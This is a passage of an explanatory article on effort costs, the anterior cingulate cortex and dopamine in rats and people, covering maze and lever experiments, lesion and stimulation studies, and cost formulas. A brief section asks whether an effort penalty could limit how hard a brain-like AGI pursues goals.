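# Effort Costs, Dopamine and the Anterior Cingulate Cortex: Could They Limit How Hard an AI Pursues Its Goals?

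## What are effort costs, and how do researchers measure willingness to work?

An effort cost is how much an option's value to an agent falls because of the work it requires. Foraging animals face effort costs because the best food is often not the nearest, and people face them when deciding whether a better-paid job is worth the longer hours. Neuroscientists call this kind of choice effort-based decision making. They want to know how the brain compares work with reward, and why some people with depression or Parkinson's disease stop finding the work worthwhile.

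A common experiment starts with a hungry rat at the foot of a T-shaped maze. One arm holds two food pellets. The other holds four, but the rat has to climb a 30-centimeter wire-mesh barrier to reach them. In *Unilateral medial frontal cortex lesions cause a cognitive decision-making deficit in rats*, Croxson, Walton and colleagues (2014) trained rats on this choice, and every rat climbed for the four pellets on more than 75% of trials.

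The barrier arm is the high-effort option, which offers a larger reward for more work. The effort cost is how much the climb reduces the value of the four pellets to the rat. The rat also faces an opportunity cost, which is the value of what it could have gained by spending the same time or resources on something else. The experimenters lifted each rat out before it could visit the other arm, so a rat that climbed gave up the two easy pellets there. Vigor is the speed or force with which the rat climbs. Persistence is how long it keeps pursuing a goal it has started on, for example by trying the barrier again after slipping back.

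### Starting, working hard and quitting

"Willingness to work" can mean that an agent starts readily, that it works hard once started, or that it is slow to quit. An agent can show one of these without the others. *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* (Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues, 2018) defines vigor as the local rate of a behavior, meaning the rate while the animal is working, and persistence as the maintenance of the behavior over time. If one rat presses a lever 60 times a minute for ten minutes and another presses 30 times a minute for twenty, both make 600 presses, so the total doesn't show that the first rat had more vigor and the second more persistence.

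Real data show the same distinction. *The Neurobiology of Activational Aspects of Motivation* (Salamone and Correa, 2023) describes rats that took many more long breaks after a dopamine-depleting drug but pressed only slightly more slowly within each run of presses. An experimenter who counted only total presses could easily have concluded that the drug made the rats slow.

### The simplest formula

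The simplest model of these choices subtracts work from reward:

value = reward − k × effort

The number k sets how heavily each unit of effort counts against the reward. If we measure reward in pellets and count one climb as one unit of effort, the near arm is worth 2, whatever k is, and the barrier arm is worth 4 − k. A rat with k = 0.5 values the barrier arm at 3.5 and climbs. A rat that likes food just as much but has k = 2.5 values it at 1.5 and takes the two easy pellets. The choice reverses at k = 2, where the effort of the climb cancels out the two extra pellets. *Physical and cognitive effort discounting across different reward magnitudes*, a comparison of discounting formulas, calls this kind of parameter a "laziness" index.

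Real animals choose inconsistently near the switching point. A rat there climbs on some trials and stays down on others, so researchers usually convert the difference in value into a probability of choosing each option.

The straight line is also a simplification. In *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort*, Klein-Flügge, Kennerley and colleagues (2015) asked 23 people to choose between sums of money that required squeezing a handgrip at different strengths. Every squeeze lasted 12 seconds, so a harder one took no longer. In a separate session, the same people chose between rewards that would arrive after delays of up to 75 weeks. Most of the drop in a reward's value came from the early part of the delay. Effort had the opposite pattern, with weak squeezes barely lowering the value and strong ones lowering it steeply. A curve of that shape predicted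 84% of the effort choices, compared with 77% for the hyperbolic curve that suits delay.

Many researchers now model effort cost as a parabola, a constant k times the square of effort. According to *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information*, parabolas tend to fit handgrip tasks best. It is less clear whether effort subtracts a fixed amount from a reward or shrinks it by a proportion, a question Klein-Flügge and colleagues left open. In *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort*, which measured effort as energy burned, subtracting an effort cost from the reward worked better than hyperbolic discounting for 17 of 20 participants.

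The shape of the cost curve hardly matters for the T-maze, because a single barrier height gives only two levels of effort, and any of these curves can pass through both. It matters much more for explaining when an agent quits. Suppose each further unit of work earns the same reward, r. Under the linear formula, every unit is worth r − k, so the agent either never starts or never stops. Under a parabola, each unit adds more effort cost than the last, and the agent stops when the next unit's cost would exceed r. The grip experiment varied how hard people squeezed, not how long they kept going, so it doesn't show which curve applies to a long task. The model in *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* also accounts for fatigue. It gives each person a k, then lets their willingness to work drift as fatigue builds up. Part of that fatigue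 is recoverable and part is not.

### The standard tasks

The barrier maze mostly measures whether an animal will start. Croxson and colleagues first taught rats which arm held more food, then added a barrier 15 centimeters high and raised it in steps to 30. Each rat made ten free choices a day, about five minutes apart. With gaps that long, a rat loses almost no trials by spending a few seconds climbing, so its choices are little evidence of how it values time.

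Levers give researchers finer control over how much work food requires. *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* (Salamone, Correa and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which a rat can press once for two pellets or a set number of times, from 2 to 20, for four. By raising that number, researchers can find the point at which each rat gives up on the larger reward.

In another lever task, rats can press five times for a pellet they like or eat free laboratory chow in the same chamber. Trained rats get most of their food by pressing and eat only a little chow. The task measures how an animal divides its time between working for the food it prefers and eating the free chow. Experimenters can easily detect a shift toward the chow by weighing what is left.

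In a progressive ratio schedule, the number of lever presses required for each food pellet rises during the session, after every pellet or every few pellets, until the animal stops. The highest ratio of presses to pellets it reaches is its breakpoint. Of the standard animal tasks, this one comes closest to measuring when an agent quits, and researchers have often read the breakpoint as a measure of how rewarding the food is. Salamone and colleagues object to that reading because raising the lever, which makes each press more awkward, lowers the breakpoint even though the food is the same. Putting free chow in the chamber also sharply reduces pressing.

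The linear formula shows why. Suppose a pellet is worth 10 to a rat and each press has an effort cost of 0.2. With nothing else to eat, the rat should quit when a pellet requires more than 50 presses. If it could eat free chow worth 4 instead, it should quit when a pellet requires more than 30. Only the opportunity cost has changed. A breakpoint is a fair measure of how much work an animal will do under given conditions, but researchers can't determine from it alone why the animal stopped.

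The best-known human version is the Effort Expenditure for Rewards Task, or EEfRT. In *Worth the ‘EEfRT’?*, Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues (2009) adapted it from the rodent tasks to study anhedonia, a loss of interest or pleasure that is common in depression. On each trial, participants choose between an easy and a hard task. The easy one takes 30 button presses with the index finger of the dominant hand in 7 seconds, for a chance at $1.00. The hard one takes 100 presses with the little finger of the other hand in 21 seconds, for a chance at $1.24 to $4.30. Before choosing, participants see the odds of a payout, which are 12%, 50% or 88% and the same for both tasks. The 61 students in the study chose the hard task more often when the odds were better, and those with more anhedonia chose it less often.

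The EEfRT also contains an opportunity cost. Participants had 20 minutes, and a hard trial took about 30 seconds in total, compared with 15 for an easy one. At equal odds, a hard trial must therefore offer more than $2.00 to win more money per minute than easy trials do. The payment rule weakens this trade-off somewhat. Participants were paid their winnings from two randomly drawn winning trials, so their expected bonus depended on the average size of their wins, not the number. Treadway and colleagues explained the time trade-off to everyone, but a participant who ignored it was not necessarily making a mistake.

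Most of these tasks offer a choice between two rewards, which makes it hard to tell reluctance to work from attraction to the alternative. The rat experiment in *Multi-level encoding of reward, effort and choice across the frontal cortex* offers only one. A sound signals how much food is at the far end of a corridor with a varying number of barriers, and the rat either runs for the food or declines. This isolates the decision to start about as cleanly as any current task does.

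### Ruling out other explanations

A rat may stop climbing because it has become less willing to work, or because it has lost its appetite, hurt a leg or forgotten which arm holds more food. Experimenters use control conditions to tell these explanations apart, and the formula helps show what each condition can rule out.

The most useful control in the maze puts a barrier in both arms. The arms are then worth 4 − k and 2 − k, so a rat should prefer the four pellets however large its k is. If it does, it can still climb, tell four pellets from two, and remember where the four are. Another control leaves the easy arm empty. A rat with k = 2.5 would rather take two easy pellets than climb for four, but it should still climb when the easy arm has none. Salamone and colleagues describe rats with depleted dopamine climbing in this situation.

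Neither test rules out a loss of appetite. A rat with k = 1.5 normally climbs because 4 − 1.5 is more than 2. If each pellet becomes worth half as much to the rat while k stays the same, the barrier arm is worth 0.5 and the easy arm 1, so the rat stops climbing. Yet it still prefers the four pellets when both arms have barriers, and it still climbs when the easy arm is empty. A rat with a higher k could produce the same results.

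The chow task deals with this problem better. An animal that still wants food but minds the work more should press less but eat more chow. Rats that have eaten beforehand press less and also eat less chow, and appetite-suppressing drugs do not raise chow intake either. Researchers can also offer both foods for free to check that the animal's preference between them has not changed. With people, researchers often estimate sensitivity to effort and sensitivity to reward as separate numbers. Trinh (2025) did this in a doctoral thesis, *Machine learning approaches to uncover the neural mechanisms of motivated behaviour*, and related the two to partly different features of brain anatomy.

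Some controls are specific to one experiment. Chemotherapy can damage nerves and make surfaces unpleasant to touch, so *Effects of chemotherapy on cognitive and physical effort-based decision-making tasks in rats* used a flat patch with the barrier's texture in the easy arm. Treadway and colleagues checked whether fatigue or weak fingers explained their results and found that every participant completed at least 96% of the trials. This suggests that participants were able to do the tasks, but because almost nobody gave up partway, the EEfRT provides very little information about persistence.

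Time is harder to separate from effort, because twenty presses take longer than one. Some lever experiments equalize the delay before food arrives and vary only the number of presses. Salamone and Correa conclude from such work that dopamine loss makes animals sensitive to the amount of pressing, apart from the time it takes.

### The brain regions and dopamine

Two brain regions come up throughout this research. The anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, helps to weigh effort against reward and to sustain effortful action. Walton, Bannerman and Rushworth (2002) found in *The role of rat medial frontal cortex in effort-based decision making* that rats with damage to the surrounding frontal area shift to the easy arm. The nucleus accumbens is the lower part of the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, and dopamine there strongly affects willingness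 to work for reward. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that acts on more than one timescale. Phasic dopamine comes in bursts and dips lasting roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds, which signal that events are better or worse than expected. Tonic dopamine is the slowly changing background level, which many researchers link to vigor. The two interact, since the background level determines how many receptors are already occupied when a burst arrives.

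Phasic dopamine is at least partly learned. An animal's dopamine neurons at first fire when food arrives, but after training they fire at the cue that predicts the food instead. O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues (2007), in *PVLV*, explain this with two learning systems, primary value and learned value. The primary value system compares the reward that arrives with the reward it expected, and gradually cancels the dopamine burst for food that arrives when expected. The learned value system attaches value to cues, such as the jingle of a leash that tells a dog a walk is coming. It updates only when a reward is present or expected, so the interval between the jingle and the walk does not erase what it has learned. O'Reilly and colleagues place primary value learning in the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens, and learned value in the amygdala. Mollick, Hazy and colleagues (2020), in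 *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine*, extended the model to unpleasant outcomes and to the circuits that produce dips in dopamine firing.

PVLV models reward and punishment and does not treat effort separately, but a similar distinction is useful for costs. A primary cost signal is a built-in measurement of effort, energy or time. A learned cost estimate is the agent's prediction, based on experience, of a plan's primary cost. The rat at the fork of the maze has not climbed anything yet, so it has to choose using an estimate.

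### From brains to brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can learn and do the full range of human intellectual work. A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AGI that uses principles of learning and motivation similar to the brain's. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, and its output starts out useless but improves with experience. It includes the cortex and the striatum, and therefore both the ACC and the accumbens. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies drives and reward signals. It has no direct access to abstract ideas such as debt or popularity, which exist only as learned content in the learning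 subsystem.

Byrnes points out that the builders of a brain-like AGI could put drives into its steering subsystem that no animal has. One candidate is a penalty on effort and time. The design question is whether they could set this penalty to limit how hard and how long the AGI works on a goal, even when continuing would achieve more.

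## What happens to effortful choice when the anterior cingulate cortex is damaged?

Rats with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) usually stop climbing the barrier for the larger reward, although they can still climb it and still prefer more food. Several laboratories have repeated this result since 2002, and it is the main reason for thinking that the ACC matters for effort. Its exact role is less clear. Rats with the same damage behave normally on some other tasks that seem to take as much effort, and video of the maze suggests that part of the impairment arises after the rat has turned toward the barrier.

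### Lesions in the barrier maze

Most of these experiments use excitotoxic lesions, in which the surgeon injects a chemical that kills nerve cells by overstimulating them. Control rats, called shams, have the surgery without the toxin.

In *The role of rat medial frontal cortex in effort-based decision making*, rats chose the barrier arm on almost every trial before surgery and the easy arm on almost every trial afterward. They went back to the larger reward in a control test with a barrier in both arms, and also when the experimenters lowered the barrier or increased the larger reward relative to the smaller one. Holec, Pirot and Euston (2014), in *Not all effort is equal*, describe that last change as a shift from four pellets versus two pellets to five pellets versus one.

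The simple formula, reward minus k times effort, can reproduce all of this. Suppose the lesion raises a rat's k from 1 to 3. One climb now subtracts more than the two extra pellets add, so the rat takes the easy arm. With five pellets behind the barrier and one in the easy arm, the barrier arm is worth 2 and the easy arm 1, so the rat climbs. It also climbs when the rewards are four pellets and two but a lower barrier halves the effort, because the barrier arm is then worth 2.5 and the easy arm 2. Any k between 2 and 4 gives the same pattern. But the formula only describes how the choices changed, and many different kinds of damage could make a rat behave as if k had risen.

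Those lesions covered most of the medial frontal cortex, including the prelimbic and infralimbic areas below the ACC. The same laboratory then damaged the ACC in one group of rats and the prelimbic and infralimbic areas in another. Rats with ACC lesions switched to the easy arm on nearly every trial, while rats with prelimbic and infralimbic lesions kept climbing like the controls. On a memory task, the prelimbic and infralimbic group had trouble learning the rule, but the ACC group did not. The switch to the easy option is therefore unlikely to be a general effect of sizable frontal injury.

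Climbing also takes a little longer than walking, so a rat that had become impatient might avoid the barrier too. Rudebeck, Walton and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Separate neural pathways process different decision costs* by comparing ACC lesions with lesions of the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe. ACC lesions changed how much effort rats would put in for a reward, and orbitofrontal lesions changed how long they would wait for one. The researchers concluded that the brain has two independent systems, one for effort and one for delay.

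### Laborious tasks that lesioned rats still do

An early study cast doubt on the claim that the ACC is necessary for effortful choice in general. In *Involvement of the rat anterior cingulate cortex in control of instrumental responses*, Schweimer and Hauber (2005) found that rats with ACC lesions showed the usual shift to the easy arm of the maze, but quit at the same point as normal rats on a progressive ratio schedule.

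Walton, Groves and colleagues (2009), in *Comparing the role of the anterior cingulate cortex and 6-hydroxydopamine nucleus accumbens*, got a different result with levers. Their rats chose between two responses, one of which required a large, fixed number of presses for a better reward. The lesioned rats more often chose the response that took less work and earned less food.

Walton and colleagues' rats had an easier way to get food, whereas a rat on a basic progressive ratio schedule has to keep pressing or stop eating. ACC damage may therefore matter mainly when a reward that takes less effort is available, a possibility that later experiments tested more directly.

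Rats with ACC lesions also remain sensitive to how much effort food requires. In Hu (2021), rats had a limited number of nose pokes to exchange for milk. Those with lesions still adjusted how much milk they worked for when the number of pokes needed for a given amount changed, which they could not have done if they had lost all information about effort.

Two further results slightly weaken the original finding. Solinsky and Kirby (2013) found no impairment in mice with medial frontal lesions, the only clear failure to replicate that Holec and colleagues list. In the 2002 experiments, lesioned rats climbed more as they gained experience in the maze after surgery, so either other brain regions can partly take over or the rats relearn what the climb is like.

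### Rats that turn toward the barrier and back away

Holec and colleagues looked more closely at what lesioned rats do in the maze. They built a figure-eight version so that rats could run repeated laps, up to 60 in 20 minutes. They replaced the pellets with a chocolate-flavored liquid, and the high-effort arm gave about twelve times as much as the low-effort arm. To reach the larger reward, a rat had to climb 35.6 centimeters of vertical wire mesh.

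Nine rats with ACC lesions and eight sham-operated rats completed the test. The lesioned rats had climbed on 86% of trials at the end of training. On the first day of testing after surgery, they climbed on 24%, compared with 82% for the sham-operated group.

The researchers then used the video to count how often each rat turned into the high-effort arm, whether or not it climbed. In the first ten trials, lesioned rats turned in on 71% of trials and climbed on 7%, while shams turned in on 89% and climbed on 83%. Once they had turned in, shams climbed more than nine times out of ten, compared with about one in ten for lesioned rats. Many lesioned rats put their paws on the mesh as if to start, then backed off. As the session went on, the lesioned rats turned in less often and went straight to the easy arm more often.

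Holec and colleagues concluded that rats don't need the ACC to choose the high-effort arm, but seem to need it to carry on once they meet the obstacle. The evidence for the second claim is much better than for the first. The difference in initial choice, 71% versus 89%, narrowly missed the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.052) and was well short of the stricter threshold used for multiple comparisons, but with so few rats it could still be real. The gap between turning into the arm and climbing the obstacle is far too large to dismiss as chance.

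A rise in effort cost could also produce this pattern. Before surgery, these rats had learned how much effort the climb took. If the lesion made climbing harder, or made it seem harder, a rat would discover this only when it reached the mesh. It would enter the arm based on its old estimate, back out, and gradually learn to avoid the arm, as these rats did.

Holec and colleagues consider a motor version of this idea. The ACC has strong connections to nearby motor areas and some direct connections to the spinal cord, so damage there might make climbing slightly clumsy. When both arms had barriers, the lesioned rats climbed more for the larger reward, which rules out gross disability, but they still did so less often than the sham-operated rats. The researchers suspected that the lesioned rats had formed a habit of going to the easy side.

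Other tests in the same maze produced weaker effects. When the ramp rose every ten trials, from flat to 50.8 centimeters, lesioned rats climbed slightly less overall, but their climbing declined no faster as the ramp got higher. When rats that had been running without a ramp suddenly faced one 50.8 centimeters high, both groups largely gave up. Holec and colleagues suggest that ACC damage changes choices only when the reward is barely worth the effort. But these tests came later in the series, after the lesioned rats had had several days to adapt.

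#### Heavy levers and an exposed bridge

If the ACC handled physical effort in general, lesions should also have made rats less willing to lift weights. Holec and colleagues tested this by attaching a weight to the lever that gave the larger reward. When the weight was 20% of the rats' body weight, ten lesioned rats and nine sham-operated rats all took part, and both groups pressed the heavy lever on well over 90% of trials, so the task was probably too easy to reveal a difference.

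With the heavy lever set at 40% of body weight, the task was nearly too hard, and only 12 of 20 rats completed the training, leaving six in each group. Four of the six lesioned rats behaved like the sham-operated rats. The other two chose the heavy lever at first but usually failed to push it all the way down, which earned them nothing, and they soon stopped trying. Giving up is a sensible response when effort brings no reward, but the pattern also fits the suspicion of a mild motor problem.

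In a third experiment, the researchers tested 24 rats that had never lifted weights, half of them with lesions. As the weight increased, both groups chose the heavy lever less often, and the decline was equally steep in each. This is the most convincing of the three results, because the weights clearly deterred the rats and the groups were larger.

The last task tested what Holec and colleagues call courage. They removed the walls and floorboards from the high-reward arm of another maze, leaving a wire-mesh bridge that rats instinctively avoid. Under bright light, choices of that arm fell from 96% to 55% in nine sham-operated rats and from 96% to 41% in eleven lesioned rats, but the difference between groups was not significant. The sham-operated rats chose the arm more often as the session went on, rising from 32% in the first ten trials to 67% in the last ten, while the lesioned rats did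 not reliably do so. ACC damage may make rats slower to get used to a frightening place, but it did not make them more reluctant to enter it at the start.

### Connections with the amygdala and the accumbens

Researchers can test whether two brain regions have to work together by damaging one in the left half of the brain and the other in the right. Each half then has only one of the two regions working. Control animals have both lesions on the same side, which leaves the other half with an intact pair. If only the lesions on opposite sides impair the behavior being tested, the connection between the regions probably matters.

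Hauber and Sommer (2009) applied this method to the ACC and the nucleus accumbens. Crossed lesions impaired rats in the barrier maze and same-side lesions did not, as one would expect if the accumbens needs a signal from the ACC to support the climb.

Croxson and colleagues tried to extend the result to dopamine by combining a medial frontal lesion on one side with dopamine loss on the same or the opposite side, in groups of five or six rats. Sham-operated rats chose the barrier about 72% of the time after surgery. All four lesion groups began below 20%, including the same-side groups meant as controls. In a second experiment, a frontal lesion on one side was enough by itself to change the rats' choices.

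It is therefore unsafe to make the usual assumption that one intact hemisphere is enough for this task. Hauber and Sommer's conclusion still holds for their own animals, because their same-side group performed normally. Croxson and colleagues made larger lesions that included the prelimbic and infralimbic areas, which might explain the discrepancy. However, damage to those areas alone does not stop rats from climbing.

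The one-sided lesions also provided an unusually good test of whether movement problems explained the results. The lesions had a greater effect when the barrier was on the side opposite the damage, yet the rats showed no turning bias in separate tests. Rats with one-sided damage to midbrain dopamine cells did have a turning bias but chose normally in the maze. A general difficulty in moving toward one side therefore can't explain the effect of the frontal lesions, though a subtle difficulty with climbing still might.

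The basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe that learns which things are rewarding or dangerous, also seems to belong to the circuit. Floresco and Ghods-Sharifi (2007) linked it with the ACC in effort-based choice, and temporarily shutting it down on both sides of the brain makes rats less willing to work for the larger reward. According to the review *Training Willpower*, amygdala neurons represent how much reward each option offers and pass this on to the ACC. The ACC combines it with the cost of each action and sends the result to the accumbens, which helps turn it into behavior. The lesion studies are better evidence that these regions are connected than that each has the role described, because disrupting the circuit at any point changes choice in much the same way.

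### Recording from ACC neurons and switching them off

In recordings from rats, Hillman and Bilkey (2010) found ACC neurons that fired selectively for whichever arm of the barrier maze offered the better balance of reward and effort. In monkeys, Kennerley and colleagues (2009) found neurons in the dorsal, or upper, ACC that carried information about both expected reward and expected effort. These results suggest that the region weighs costs against benefits.

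Cowen and colleagues (2012) found timing that fits that idea less well. In their rats, ACC activity did not clearly distinguish the options while the rats were choosing, but it did reflect effort just before they exerted it. Holec and colleagues think this supports their view that the ACC matters most after the choice.

Newer methods can switch neurons off for minutes or seconds in an otherwise intact brain, which avoids weeks of recovery and relearning. Hart, Blair and colleagues (2020), in *Chemogenetic Modulation and Single-Photon Calcium Imaging in Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, gave some rats a gene for an artificial receptor that let a drug inhibit the ACC neurons carrying it. Other rats received a receptor that let the drug excite those neurons instead. All the rats pressed a lever for sucrose pellets on a progressive ratio schedule, sometimes with free chow in the chamber.

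Inhibiting the ACC reduced lever pressing when chow was available but not when pressing was the only way to get food. This looks very much like the contrast between the earlier lever studies, but within one experiment.

It is also a problem for the idea that the lesion simply raises k. The rat in the earlier lever example should quit at 50 presses per pellet without chow and at 30 with it. If the cost of a press rises from 0.2 to 0.25, those limits fall to 40 and 24, so the rat should press less in both conditions. Hart and colleagues saw a reduction only when chow was present. Their sessions lasted just 30 minutes, so some rats without chow may have run out of time before they reached their limit, which would hide a rise in cost. However, Schweimer and Hauber's lesioned rats also had normal breakpoints.

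Exciting the ACC also reduced pressing when chow was available. If activity in the region simply increased effort, exciting it should have increased pressing. Hart and colleagues argue that a stable pattern of activity in the ACC represents the relative value of the available options, and that raising or lowering the activity disrupts this pattern. In three other rats, they used miniature microscopes to follow individual neurons and found weaker responses to pressing and to sucrose in sessions with chow. They suggest that the weaker signal was easier to disrupt.

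In marmosets, too much activity in the ACC can also reduce willingness to work. In *Fractionating Blunted Reward Processing Characteristic of Anhedonia*, over-activating the subgenual ACC, a lower and more forward part of the region, reduced three animals' breakpoints by about 70% without changing their preference for sucrose or how much of it they drank. This result is only loosely comparable to the rat work because it comes from three animals and involves a different part of the ACC.

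In *A Common Stay-on-Goal Mechanism in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, González, Malvaez and colleagues (2025) used light to inhibit the ACC for at most two seconds at a time. The light came on when a pellet arrived and went off when the rat collected it or pressed the lever again. Even with such brief inhibition, the rats made fewer presses and had lower breakpoints. They collected their pellets as quickly as before, which suggests they still wanted them.

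The rats worked less even at moments when their ACC was not being inhibited, so ACC activity during reward collection may help keep the goal worth returning to for the next round of presses. A second task in the same study, which involved little work, gives some support to this idea. Rats learned that a certain sound always meant food was coming, and inhibiting the ACC during the 30-second sound made them check the food port less often. González and colleagues propose that in both tasks the ACC keeps an animal directed toward a valuable, reliable reward.

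Other experiments found effects even when no food was available for less effort. Vázquez, Maulhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Optogenetic Inhibition of Rat Anterior Cingulate Cortex Impairs the Ability to Initiate*, inhibited the ACC while rats performed a two-choice task for reward. The rats started fewer trials, took longer to start them, made more mistakes and were less able to finish their sessions. In *Role of Anterior Cingulate Cortex in Instrumental Learning*, Aly-Mahmoud, Carlier and colleagues (2017) blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the ACC while rats were learning to push a lever for food. The rats hardly worked, but those that had watched a trained rat do the task still learned from watching. After the infusions stopped, the rats could learn by doing again, but their willingness to work did not fully return. If the experiment had measured only lever pushing, this would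 have looked like a failure to learn.

### Stroke, apathy and electrical stimulation in people

The most dramatic human counterpart is akinetic mutism, in which people are awake and physically able to move and speak but do almost nothing on their own initiative. It can follow damage to the ACC and neighboring areas on both sides of the brain. Such injuries usually cross anatomical borders, so it is difficult to attribute the whole syndrome to one region.

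Apathy is milder and much more common. Le Heron and colleagues define it as a loss of motivation that shows up as less goal-directed behavior. They report that it affects about half of people with Alzheimer's disease and up to 90% of those with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rarer degenerative disease. Across many conditions, brain imaging links apathy to changes in the ACC, the medial orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum.

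One of their interviews shows how apathy can leave enjoyment partly intact. A woman with disease of the brain's small blood vessels had once sewn all her daughter's clothes but now mostly watched television. Her mood was good. She laughed about annoying her husband and enjoyed going to the cinema when her daughter took her. Asked whether she would like to sew again, she replied that part of her wanted to say yes and part of her couldn't be bothered. Small-vessel disease is widespread in the brain, so her case isn't evidence about the ACC in particular. But like the rats, she still liked the outcome and no longer made the effort to get it.

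We can't tell from patients' behavior whether their effort costs have risen. The review *From movement to motivation* reports that people with apathy are more sensitive to effort. It also reports that they have weaker connectivity between the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, and the anterior midcingulate cortex. This second region lies just behind the front end of the cingulate, and many researchers include it in the ACC. Patients might have both higher effort costs and a weaker link from motivation to movement.

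Electrical stimulation gives some evidence about the reverse condition. When Parvizi and colleagues (2013) stimulated the anterior midcingulate cortex in two patients, they reported feeling a challenge approaching and being determined to get through it. This will to persevere is hard to explain if the region simply measures how unpleasant effort is. But these are two people's reports of their feelings, and they don't show that either patient would have worked longer.

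Brain imaging provides less direct evidence, because activity that accompanies effort need not cause it. *A neurometabolic mechanism involving dmPFC/dACC lactate in physical effort-based decision-making* reports that activity in and around the dorsal ACC at the moment of choice rose with the amount of effort people chose, even after controlling for the option's value and deliberation time. The researchers interpret this activity as an energizing signal, but a running estimate of effort cost would rise in the same way.

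Kukkonen, Braem and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct roles of anterior cingulate and subcortical regions supporting effort evaluation*, tried to separate weighing effort from preparing to exert it. In one phase of their task, people learned how much mental effort and reward a trial involved, and in another they got ready to perform it. During the evaluation phase, regions usually associated with value responded to high reward and low effort. They found distinct roles for the ACC and subcortical regions across the two phases, so averaging brain activity over a whole trial can easily mix up the two processes.

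### Pricing effort, energizing action or maintaining a plan

The claim that the ACC computes effort cost is ambiguous. Rats with ACC damage climb the barrier less, which suggests that the ACC is not the brain's only source of information about effort. If it were, removing it should make rats ignore the barrier and climb more, since four pellets beat two. Hu's rats also kept responding to changes in how much work food required. A more plausible version of the claim is that the ACC combines effort with reward, and that damage biases the combination against work. This explains the original maze results and the recordings well. It doesn't easily explain why breakpoints stay normal when no other food is available, or why rats with ACC damage lift heavy weights as readily as controls do.

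Another proposal is that the ACC energizes a choice the animal has already made. This explains why Holec and colleagues' rats turned in and then failed to climb, and it fits akinetic mutism better than any theory about comparing two options. It also fits the rats that started fewer trials in Vázquez and colleagues' experiment. But losing this signal should have reduced lever pressing with or without chow, and the effect should have been obvious when the lever was heavy. The ACC could still energize only some actions, but proponents would then have to specify which ones.

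Holroyd and McClure (2015), in *Hierarchical control over effortful behavior by rodent medial frontal cortex*, propose an explanation based on how long an activity lasts and how it is organized. Behavior has levels, so that flying to London involves booking a flight, which involves moving a cursor across a screen. In their computational model, the ACC uses information about reward to select the whole task, then guides the striatum in selecting the individual actions. In the maze, the task would be to get the large reward by climbing the barrier. Guidance from the ACC would keep the rat on that task when the mesh was in front of it and easier food was a few steps away. If damage weakened that guidance, the rat would choose each action more on its immediate merits and would often not climb.

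Holroyd and McClure's simulations reproduce how animals with medial frontal lesions perform on both physical and mental effort tasks. The researchers built the model to explain such results, so later experiments are a fairer test. González and colleagues' finding that a brief interruption at the food port reduces later pressing fits the model well. The difference between the lever tasks also fits, because a single heavy press is over quickly, whereas a long series of presses gives the rat many chances to switch to something easier. The normal breakpoints are harder to explain, because they also require long series of presses. A defender could reasonably reply that a well-practiced rat with nothing else to eat needs little guidance to continue, but Vázquez and colleagues' rats had no easier source of food either, and they still had trouble staying on task.

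The bridge experiment is also hard to reconcile with the model. Crossing an exposed bridge for food when a safe arm is available also seems to require sticking to a plan, but ACC lesions did not significantly reduce crossings overall. Waiting fits the model more easily, because if a rat commits to the delayed reward and then cannot change its mind, there is nothing left for the ACC to maintain.

On balance, the maintenance account covers more of the evidence than the other two, mainly because it explains why the effect depends on an available alternative. Subtle motor problems remain a plausible explanation for the barrier results, but they can't explain why ACC damage reduces the same lever pressing only when there is chow in the chamber. A cleaner test would compare one heavy press with many light ones requiring the same total work, offer the same easy alternative in both tasks, and check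 whether ACC damage affects only the longer one. Holec and colleagues' experiment with weights and Walton and colleagues' experiment with repeated presses together come close to that comparison, but they used different rats, rewards and levers.

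## Does dopamine change the value of reward, the price of effort or the pace of work?

Rats with too little dopamine in the nucleus accumbens behave much like rats with ACC damage. They switch to the food that is easier to get, although they still prefer the better food and can still work for it. Raising dopamine often has the opposite effect in both rodents and people. Researchers mostly agree on these findings but not on the explanation. Dopamine might make effort count for less, make reward count for more, or speed up whatever the animal is doing. The first two explanations fit the choice experiments better than the third but are hard to tell apart from each other.

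### Lowering dopamine in rats

Researchers can lower dopamine in the accumbens alone by injecting it with 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that destroys the fibers that release dopamine. They can also block D1 or D2 receptors, the two main kinds of molecule through which dopamine acts on other cells. A third option is to give tetrabenazine, a drug that prevents nerve cells from storing dopamine for release. It depletes some related chemicals too, but its largest effect is on dopamine in the striatum. Doctors prescribe it for Huntington's disease, and it makes some patients depressed and tired.

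Salamone and colleagues describe the same result from all of these treatments. In the barrier maze, treated rats more often choose the two pellets with no barrier in the way. In the lever task, they press less for the pellets they prefer and eat more of the free chow. When the maze has no barrier, they go to the four pellets as usual.

Randall, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *The VMAT-2 Inhibitor Tetrabenazine Affects Effort-Related Decision Making*, measured how this shift grows with the dose. Fourteen rats worked on a progressive ratio schedule with free chow in the chamber. The price of a pellet started at one press and rose by one after every 15 pellets, and the lever stopped working if a rat went two minutes without earning one. Over several weeks, each rat received four doses of tetrabenazine and a dummy injection, in random order. These are the averages for the seven rats that pressed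 most after the dummy injection:

| Tetrabenazine (mg/kg) | Lever presses | Most presses per pellet | Chow eaten (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,059 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.25 | 614 | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 338 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 174 | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| 1.0 | 101 | 3.3 | 8.4 |

The other seven rats pressed only 82 times after the dummy injection and already ate 9.5 grams of chow. The highest dose cut their presses to 31 but left their chow intake about the same. Chow intake in the whole group did not rise significantly because half the rats pressed so little even without the drug.

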